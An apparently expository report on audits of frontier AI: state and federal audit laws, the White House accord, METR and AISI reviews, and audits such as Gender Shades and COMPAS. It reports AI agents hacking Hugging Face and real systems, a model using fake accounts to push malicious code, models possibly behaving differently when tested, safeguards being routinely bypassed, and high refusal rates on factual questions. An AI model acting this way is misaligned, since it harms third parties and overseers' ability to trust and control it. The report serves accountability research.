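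The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any important departures and recommend improvements. The report must also describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The developer also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and the Act allows redactions even if they ask for access to the report. The Attorney General, the only official who can sue for penalties, may therefore have to decide whether to do so without seeing the most sensitive findings. As in California, the developer must justify its redactions where it can, so officials will at least know that material has been removed.

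#### Penalties

A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens can't sue under the Act. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their second level of audit costs about $1 million, so a developer's first fine might be no larger than what it saved by skipping the audit. The damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

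The Act also has no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report. A client or investor might sue under general law, but the state can't withdraw the auditor's licence because it doesn't issue one.

The companies facing these audits helped shape the rules. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. Legislators also moved the start of the audit requirement from 2027 to 2028. That cooperation may make the audits more practical, and the delay is reasonable when so few people are qualified to do them. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement takes effect.

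### The FRONTIER Act and judging whether safeguards are adequate

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would go much further. It sets out two kinds of audit.

The first closely follows the Illinois audit and applies to any frontier developer that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would cover a start-up with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending, which Illinois would leave out. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own framework, but the Commerce Department would first set minimum requirements for frameworks, making it harder for a developer to pass by promising little.

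The second applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. It would require them to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. In the example above, the verifier would have to decide whether 80 per cent was a sensible threshold.

The process would run as follows.

1. The verifier examines the developer's documents, systems and staff, and reports at least every six months. It sends the report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no chance to soften the official copy.
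2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will fix any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those repairs are enough.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer publishes a redacted version and sends the department its own account, including the verifier's opinion.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. Developers that broke the rules would face fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued.

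Verifiers could lose their licence for misleading the department, failing to stay independent or approving models that turned out to lack adequate safeguards. In the last case, a verifier could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice. But developers would still choose their own verifiers, and the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Someone injured by a disaster could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. That protection might persuade more firms to take on risky work, but it would also remove one of the usual penalties for doing it badly.

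The bill's standard is also difficult to apply. It treats mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to compare, for instance, the value of faster medical research with a small chance of an engineered epidemic. Two honest verifiers could disagree by a factor of a hundred about that chance. The department would set minimum requirements for assessments and approve each verifier's methods, which might bring their answers closer together, but those answers could still be wrong.

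Congress had not passed a federal law by the end of September 2026. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and President Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

### Proposals in California and Virginia

A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and let people report misconduct. Buyers could then see who is auditing and whether others have complained, but enrolment wouldn't by itself establish that an auditor is competent.

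As first drafted, SB 813, another 2025 bill, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. Developers would have had a reason to seek certification without being forced to, but if the certifier was lenient, the injured person would have borne the loss. Virginia legislators have also considered outside verification, in HB 797. Legislators often rewrite or abandon such bills, and California's two-year session ended in August 2026, so a developer should check the official record before treating any of the three as law.

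### The White House accord

While Congress remained deadlocked, Trump signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company is to put four layers in place.

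1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

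The arrangement resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor added. As in Illinois, the auditor would start from the company's own controls. Whether controls "work as intended" depends on what the company intended, so an auditor could approve a weak control that met a modest goal.

#### The incident behind it

Earlier in 2026, autonomous agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Duball describes the hack as the start of the latest push for safety. He also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about cybersecurity months before, and that testing had gone ahead without adequate security checks.

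If that report is right, a good auditor might have found part of the company's problem by reading internal messages and interviewing staff, which could have shown that employees were worried and that managers had not acted. An auditor who only compared written policies with test results could easily have missed it. The Illinois statute gives auditors access to "materials", whereas the FRONTIER Act would explicitly also give them access to staff and systems.

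Before the accord, the government had responded with another voluntary framework, which came out of a meeting between the companies and officials at the White House in early August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy.

#### Arguments for and against it

Supporters present the accord as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start", and its text leaves open the possibility that legislators will later turn the commitments into law. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, said that it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that innovation includes better safety methods (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Voluntary commitments can also take effect quickly, so the six companies could have auditors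 at work a year before Illinois requires them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He argued that companies would behave because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). This is partly true, since OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident. But a company bears only part of the losses from a disaster, and the people harmed bear the rest.

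Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made a similar objection. He told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, questioned the trust in companies to police themselves and pointed to the recent hacks. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking or had previously committed to some of the promised steps.

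The accord's most obvious weakness is its lack of penalties. Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord also doesn't define independence, as Desai complained, so a company could hire a firm that also sells it consulting and still claim to have met its commitment.

#### The December deadlines

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, adopted its charter in October. On 3 December, the task force agreed with the companies on dates for what *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) still calls a "nonbinding accord".

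*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists deadlines for AI companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no set completion date.

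The order is awkward because companies have four weeks to hire an auditor and another month to settle the standards the auditor will presumably use. An auditor who signs in December could help make the standards clear enough to test. But the auditor could also help write the standards and then check whether the company meets them, which is the conflict of interest that financial regulators tried to prevent after Enron. A company can avoid this by having someone else write the standards and by agreeing the audit's scope after they are final.

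### Comparing the four regimes

The table applies the six questions from the start of the report. The FRONTIER Act column covers only the second kind of audit, for the largest developers.

| Question | Digital Services Act | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act (a bill) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The platform | The developer | Presumably the developer, which hires the verifier | Presumably the company |
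| Who chooses the auditor and the scope? | The platform chooses; the law sets the scope | The developer chooses and writes the framework; the law sets the rest of the scope | The developer chooses a licensed verifier; the law sets the scope | The company chooses; the accord sets a general scope |
| Who grants access? | The platform must, to data and premises | The developer must, to necessary materials | The developer must, to materials, staff and systems | The company, on terms it negotiates |
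| Who controls publication? | The platform, which may remove confidential parts; regulators see everything | The developer, which may redact; officials receive the redacted copy | The developer, which may redact; officials see everything and can review redactions | The company; the December deadlines include no publication date |
| To whom does the auditor answer? | The platform | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department | The company, including its board committee |
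| Who can impose a consequence? | The Commission: up to 6% of worldwide turnover | The Attorney General: up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The Attorney General, or state counterparts that opt in, through the courts: up to $1 million per violation per day. Commerce can suspend a model | Nobody, under the accord itself |

The company selects its own auditor in all four regimes. None adopts the main change made in Gujarat, where someone other than the audited company assigned and paid the auditors. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the state's administrative costs. It could also have collected the price of the audits through the same system and hired the auditors itself.

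A developer can comply with the Illinois statute through a federal law, regulation or guidance document if the state decides that the federal rules require equivalent independent audits, among other conditions. The FRONTIER Act might qualify if Congress passed it. The accord almost certainly wouldn't in its present form, because it requires nothing. The six companies may therefore have an auditor working under the accord in 2027 and still need an audit that meets the Illinois rules in 2028. They could hire the same firm for both, since Illinois has no rule on rotation. That firm would already have earned a year of fees from the client when it began its first compulsory audit.

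## Reviews by outside evaluators with the developer's permission

Some organisations examine frontier models without charging the developer. METR, a US non-profit, measures what AI models can do and reviews companies' arguments that their models are safe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models that companies volunteer. Neither can require a developer to provide a model, so both need the developer's permission.

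### From agreeing access to publishing a report

The developer and the evaluator first agree on what the evaluator may see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, and to own no shares in the company they examine. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members work on company hardware in an office Anthropic provides, and that Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis.

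OpenAI has agreed to less than Anthropic offered. In November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's offer. METR's first assessment, for example, covers a single training run, although METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

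The launch date limits how long an evaluator can test a model before release. METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. METR wrote that this was relatively short, that it had used only simple supporting software, and that more effort would probably have produced better performance from the model. The Financial Times reported that some testers of o3 had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

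OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Automation speeds up familiar tests, but people still need time to find new ways of getting a model to do something dangerous, so a hurried test is likely to make a model look safer than it is.

The evaluator then tests the model, reads the company's argument that it is safe, or does both. In 2024 AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and later reported that they could routinely get round its built-in safeguards. METR has done more reviews of companies' safety arguments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

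Before publication, the company checks the draft for confidential material, because a description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker and details of training could help a competitor. But a company could use the same right to remove an embarrassing finding. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the full and the redacted drafts of its report, so METR could see what would be left out of the public version. METR now begins its reviews by stating what the company removed and whether the conclusions depended on it.

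Under Apollo's more detailed agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can still disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

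### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models between February and July. One section dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The company had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

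On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". They started before Anthropic announced its new access for evaluators and didn't benefit from it.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing the company's comments, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions.

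Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR doesn't accept cash from AI companies for its evaluations but does accept free use of their models for research. Anthropic and its competitors normally charge for that use, so it is worth money even if METR never sells it.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the company's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

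These judgements are compatible, just as an engineer can agree that a bridge will hold today's light traffic while objecting that nobody has measured how much weight it can bear. But the reassurance lasts only while the models' capabilities stay limited, and Anthropic's next models will be more capable.

Access to the internal report also made METR more critical of Anthropic's monitoring, because the report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

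### What Anthropic had to do about it

METR couldn't fine Anthropic, delay a model or make the company answer its criticisms. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the role outside evaluators played, but not to follow their advice. Any further duty would have to come from Anthropic's own policy, which it can rewrite, or from its agreement with METR.

The review also came too late to affect the release of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models it covered. Anthropic had published that model's system card in June. A worse verdict in October might still have led the company to restrict the model.

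Companies sometimes respond without being forced to. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's previous risk report on whether its models could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR considered too small and too crudely worded to be very useful. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

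METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published one review of the original and another that took account of the expected changes, and recommended that people read the first. Anthropic could correct its report, but readers could still see what METR had thought of the version it first received. This avoids the pymetrics contract's weakness in handling repairs made before publication.

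### Deeper access and more redactions

METR's next assessment of Anthropic was much more substantial. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive permission to use the unreleased models itself.

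This access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public version of its August report, the company described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

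METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have reached that view from the public report alone.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list some of the evidence it couldn't discuss. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times. Readers have to take much of the reasoning behind that estimate on trust.

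Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious reason, because faster AI development is the danger METR was studying. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping such details from competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to the redactions.

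| | METR on misalignment, October 2026 | METR on research speed, November 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal risk report | The private report, test scores, training measurements and interviews | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, for a team of six over four months |
| What the company may withhold | Anything, including the whole review | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
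| What the evaluator may disclose about this | That Anthropic had these rights and removed nothing | That redactions happened and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect the conclusions, and any refusal to confirm a finding |
| What the company removed | Nothing | Most of the most informative evidence | Reports still to come |

The company had the strongest legal position in the first review but used it least. A formal veto therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the public will see. A company has little to remove from a review of its written argument because such a review contains much less confidential information than one based on its research data.

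### When the evaluator is a competitor

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August.

Anthropic and OpenAI each reported faults in the other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but judged o3 to be at least as well behaved as the Claude models overall. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

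A competitor has the skill to do this work and doesn't need the other company's money, but its staff answer to their own managers and investors. They might exaggerate a rival's faults to win customers, or go easy on a rival that is testing their own models at the same time, particularly since both companies want the public to trust AI. Publishing both reports gives outsiders some protection against exaggeration, because the accused company can reply, but much less against leniency.

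Commercial disputes can also interrupt access. Shortly before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude for allegedly breaking its terms, but said access for safety testing would continue.

### What developers want assessors for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, set out the developers' view in a 2025 report on third-party assessments. The report describes outside assessors as a way to confirm a company's own results, look for weaknesses in them and supply expertise the company lacks. This can help a developer make a better decision, but it doesn't require the developer to justify that decision to anyone else.

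Anthropic went further in October 2026, writing that it wants to be "publicly accountable for the decisions we're making" but can't publish all the relevant evidence, so evaluators should examine the evidence and share their conclusions. METR would then act partly on the public's behalf, much as Bovens's audit office reports to a parliament. However, the audit office has a legal right to see the accounts and a parliament's backing, while METR relies on an agreement with Anthropic to see the evidence and on its own website to publish its conclusions.

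### Whether permission softens the findings

The argument for cooperation is that a developer will show its secrets only to people it trusts. Anthropic's investigation of hacking by its models gives this some support, because it relied on transcripts that a journalist outside the company would not have had. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff found transcripts that the company's search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. The company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million.

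Gyges thinks METR gives up too much for its access. METR has only about 35 employees, and by its own account some have strong social ties to staff at AI companies. Its recent funding included a $10 million grant from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges can't prove that anyone intended the money for METR from the start. The simplest objection is that METR's staff know Anthropic can ask them to leave if they are too difficult, whoever funds METR.

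The record so far doesn't show Anthropic punishing criticism. METR wrote in May 2026 that the company hadn't supported its conclusion, and by October METR had more access than before. AISI has also published an unwelcome finding. During its tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Nor has AISI simply accepted Anthropic's explanation of why newer models behaved better. The two still disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models recognising that they were being tested.

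But METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence and methods much more than its conclusions. In the 2025 pilot, and again in May, October and November 2026, it accepted that the overall risk was low or very low. That judgement may have been correct, but it also means that none of these reviews gave Anthropic a strong reason to exclude METR from later ones. A finding that a new model was too dangerous to release could cost Anthropic a great deal of money, and nobody knows whether METR would publish it as readily, or be invited back if it did.

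Independent repetition could help settle this, as it did in Gujarat. A second evaluator could examine the same evidence under the same terms without seeing the first one's conclusions. The new agreements at OpenAI come fairly close, since METR and Apollo will both look for misbehaviour in its models, but they will ask different questions and see different material.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge whether an evaluator was competent or overly friendly (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). This is the better safeguard where companies will accept it, because it doesn't depend on finding a second trusted evaluator. The November redactions show that companies may often refuse.

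A developer may ignore even an evaluator who has nothing to fear from it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these reviews "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A developer could partly address this by guaranteeing access for several years, whatever the evaluator publishes. Apollo's team will be at OpenAI for four months and will then need the company's permission to return.

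## Auditing a system without its developer's consent

Journalists, academics and campaigners often examine a system without asking its developer for permission. These adversarial external auditors choose their own questions and decide what to publish. But they usually have no more access than an ordinary customer, and the developer can close their accounts or sue them.

### Five methods open to outsiders

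*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) adapts the audit study, a method that economists at the US housing department developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination. In one common version, researchers send employers equally good CVs under names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha" and compare the replies. They choose at random which name each employer sees, so a consistent difference in replies is strong evidence that the name caused it.

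Such studies usually estimate how common discrimination is across a whole market. Sandvig and colleagues expected audits of algorithms to focus on one company at a time, because a few companies dominate markets such as search, and expected those companies to fight back. They described five methods for auditing algorithms.

| Method | What the outsiders do | What it can establish | Main weakness |
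|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Read the program | The rules its developer wrote | The results may depend on data the reader doesn't have |
| User survey | Ask people what the system showed them, or collect their records with permission | What real users encounter | People misremember, and many things could explain a difference between them |
| Scraping | Use a program to collect pages automatically | What a site publishes, on a large scale | It shows a pattern without its cause, and often breaks the site's terms |
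| Test accounts | Create false users who differ in one respect | Whether that difference changes the result | The accounts may not behave like real people |
| Crowdsourcing | Recruit many people to use the system in a set way | The same kind of comparison, with human users | It costs more, and the recruits may be unrepresentative |

Code review has a precedent in the airline business. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines, and gave its own flights the best places on the screen. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984 regulators ordered the owners of such systems to disclose how the systems ranked flights.

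Reading a modern program's code may not be enough for an auditor to learn what it does. Reddit, the discussion site, published most of the code that ranked its posts, but expert programmers still argued in public about what it did and had to run it on data to find out. Reddit kept one part of the code secret because spammers would have exploited it.

Test accounts give better evidence of cause. If two accounts differ only in the user's stated sex, and one repeatedly sees better-paid jobs, the stated sex is the likely reason. But test accounts don't show how many real users have the same experience. Surveys come closer to real experience, but Sandvig and colleagues cite surveys in which up to half the answers to awkward questions were wrong. They considered crowdsourcing the most promising method, partly because in 2014 it seemed lawful in the United States to pay a person to use a website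 in a set way, but possibly a crime to have a program do the same.

Audit studies also deceive innocent people and waste their time, so Sandvig and colleagues would reserve them for important questions. In 2001 a Columbia University professor studying customer service sent false complaints of food poisoning to New York restaurants, and two dozen owners sued.

### Gender Shades

An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by using a product that anyone can buy. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. Programmers could send each service a photograph, and it would label the face male or female.

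The two existing sets of test photographs they examined were poorly suited to the job, because about 80 per cent of the people in one and 86 per cent in the other had lighter skin. They therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries chosen partly because women held many of the seats. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers treated the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They ran the test in April and May 2017.

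| Group | Faces (approx.) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The percentages are the shares of faces that each product mislabelled. Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the test set but accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the errors. The groups were large enough to rule out chance as the explanation. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women, for example, has a 95 per cent interval of about 16 to 26 per cent.

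Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photograph quality explained the gap, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and included people with many skin types. Microsoft's product mislabelled 24 per cent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else.

As outsiders, the auditors couldn't examine the training data to establish the cause. They suggested that skin colour itself might matter less than face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training pictures. They also didn't test whether the products could identify a particular person, which is a different task and the one that matters most when police use face recognition. None of the three companies' documentation gave results on a standard test of the audited feature, let alone the error rates by group that model cards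 were designed to report.

### Testing the named companies again

Before publishing, the auditors gave the companies a chance to respond, as security researchers do when they find a flaw in software. They sent all three a draft without company names on 19 December 2017. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

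| Company | In the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Several facts suggest that the audit caused the improvement. All three named companies released new versions within about 190 days of receiving the draft. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. The error rate fell most for the group the auditors had said was worst served. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, could have read about their competitors' problem in February, but in August their products still made many errors on darker-skinned women.

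The missing figures for 2017 weaken the comparison. Amazon's error rate might have been 31 per cent in 2017 too, or it might have fallen from 50. The auditors also chose the first three companies for reasons such as market share, not at random, so those companies may have been more willing to improve anyway. The re-test is therefore good evidence that the audit prompted the named companies to act, but it can't show how much of the difference between the two groups came from being named.

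It also can't separate the effect of publicity from that of a private warning. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the draft and two weeks after the newspaper report, so it had presumably begun work before the report. But IBM had reason to expect publication, and a warning from someone who never intended to publish might have had less effect.

IBM's own figures show why the auditor should run the re-test. The company reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its imitation of the test set, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. It had counted only faces that its software classified with at least 99 per cent confidence.

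The repairs did not cover everything the companies sold. In 2019 a US government laboratory examined 189 algorithms, many of them for checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A narrow audit can also get one fault fixed quickly while encouraging a company to create another. To make its data more varied, IBM collected pictures of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

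### COMPAS and the choice of criterion

Microsoft and IBM accepted that labelling a woman as a man was an error. The company audited two years earlier had disagreed with the auditors about what counted as unfair.

COMPAS, sold by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica matched the scores with public criminal records and checked who had been arrested for a new offence within two years. It counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

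| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Share of these that COMPAS had rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Rearrested | 1,901 | 966 |
| Share of these that COMPAS had rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Share of these who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the false-positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk, which was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe replied that the scores were fair because they had much the same predictive value for both groups. About six in ten defendants rated higher risk were arrested again, whether they were Black or white.

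Both sides calculated correctly. Suppose a score covers 1,000 people in each of two groups, and police later rearrest 500 people in group A and 300 in group B. In each group, the score flags 60 per cent of the people who are later rearrested, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are rearrested. By Northpointe's measure, the score treats the groups equally.

- In group A, the score flags 300 of the 500 people who are rearrested. These are 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in all, 200 of them wrongly. That is 40 per cent of the 500 people who are not rearrested.
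- In group B, it flags 180 of the 300 people who are rearrested, and 300 people in all, 120 of them wrongly. That is 17 per cent of the 700 people who are not rearrested.

In general, if *p* is the share of a group that is rearrested, *v* is the predictive value and *s* is the share of rearrested people whom the score flags, then:

false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*

If an imperfect score has the same predictive value for two groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, the group with the higher rearrest rate must have the higher false-positive rate. In ProPublica's data, police rearrested 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white ones, so no imperfect score could have been equal on all three measures. Northpointe could have made the false-positive rates equal, for instance by using a different cut-off for each race, but then defendants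 with the same score would have been treated differently because of their race.

Statistics can't settle which measure matters more. Predictive value helps a judge estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who would not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly held. A legislature or court has a better claim to choose between the measures than the vendor or a newsroom. In July 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges continue to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but required that judges receive written warnings, including one that some studies had questioned how the scores treated minority offenders.

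ProPublica also published its data, and another researcher later found a mistake in it. The reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not been rearrested, but had kept those who had been. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall rate of reoffending in the data from 36 to 45 per cent. The mistake distorted the predictive values, which Northpointe had used in its defence, but had little effect on the false-positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

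Both sides also measure reoffending by arrests, which are an imperfect sign of crime. If police in Broward County were more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the true reoffending rates of Black and white defendants would be closer together than the recorded rates.

### AI assistants and the news

An auditor can mark the output of a face classifier or risk score right or wrong, but general-purpose assistants write paragraphs, which auditors now need people to judge. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and rated about 3,000 answers.

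They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 per cent, and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers.

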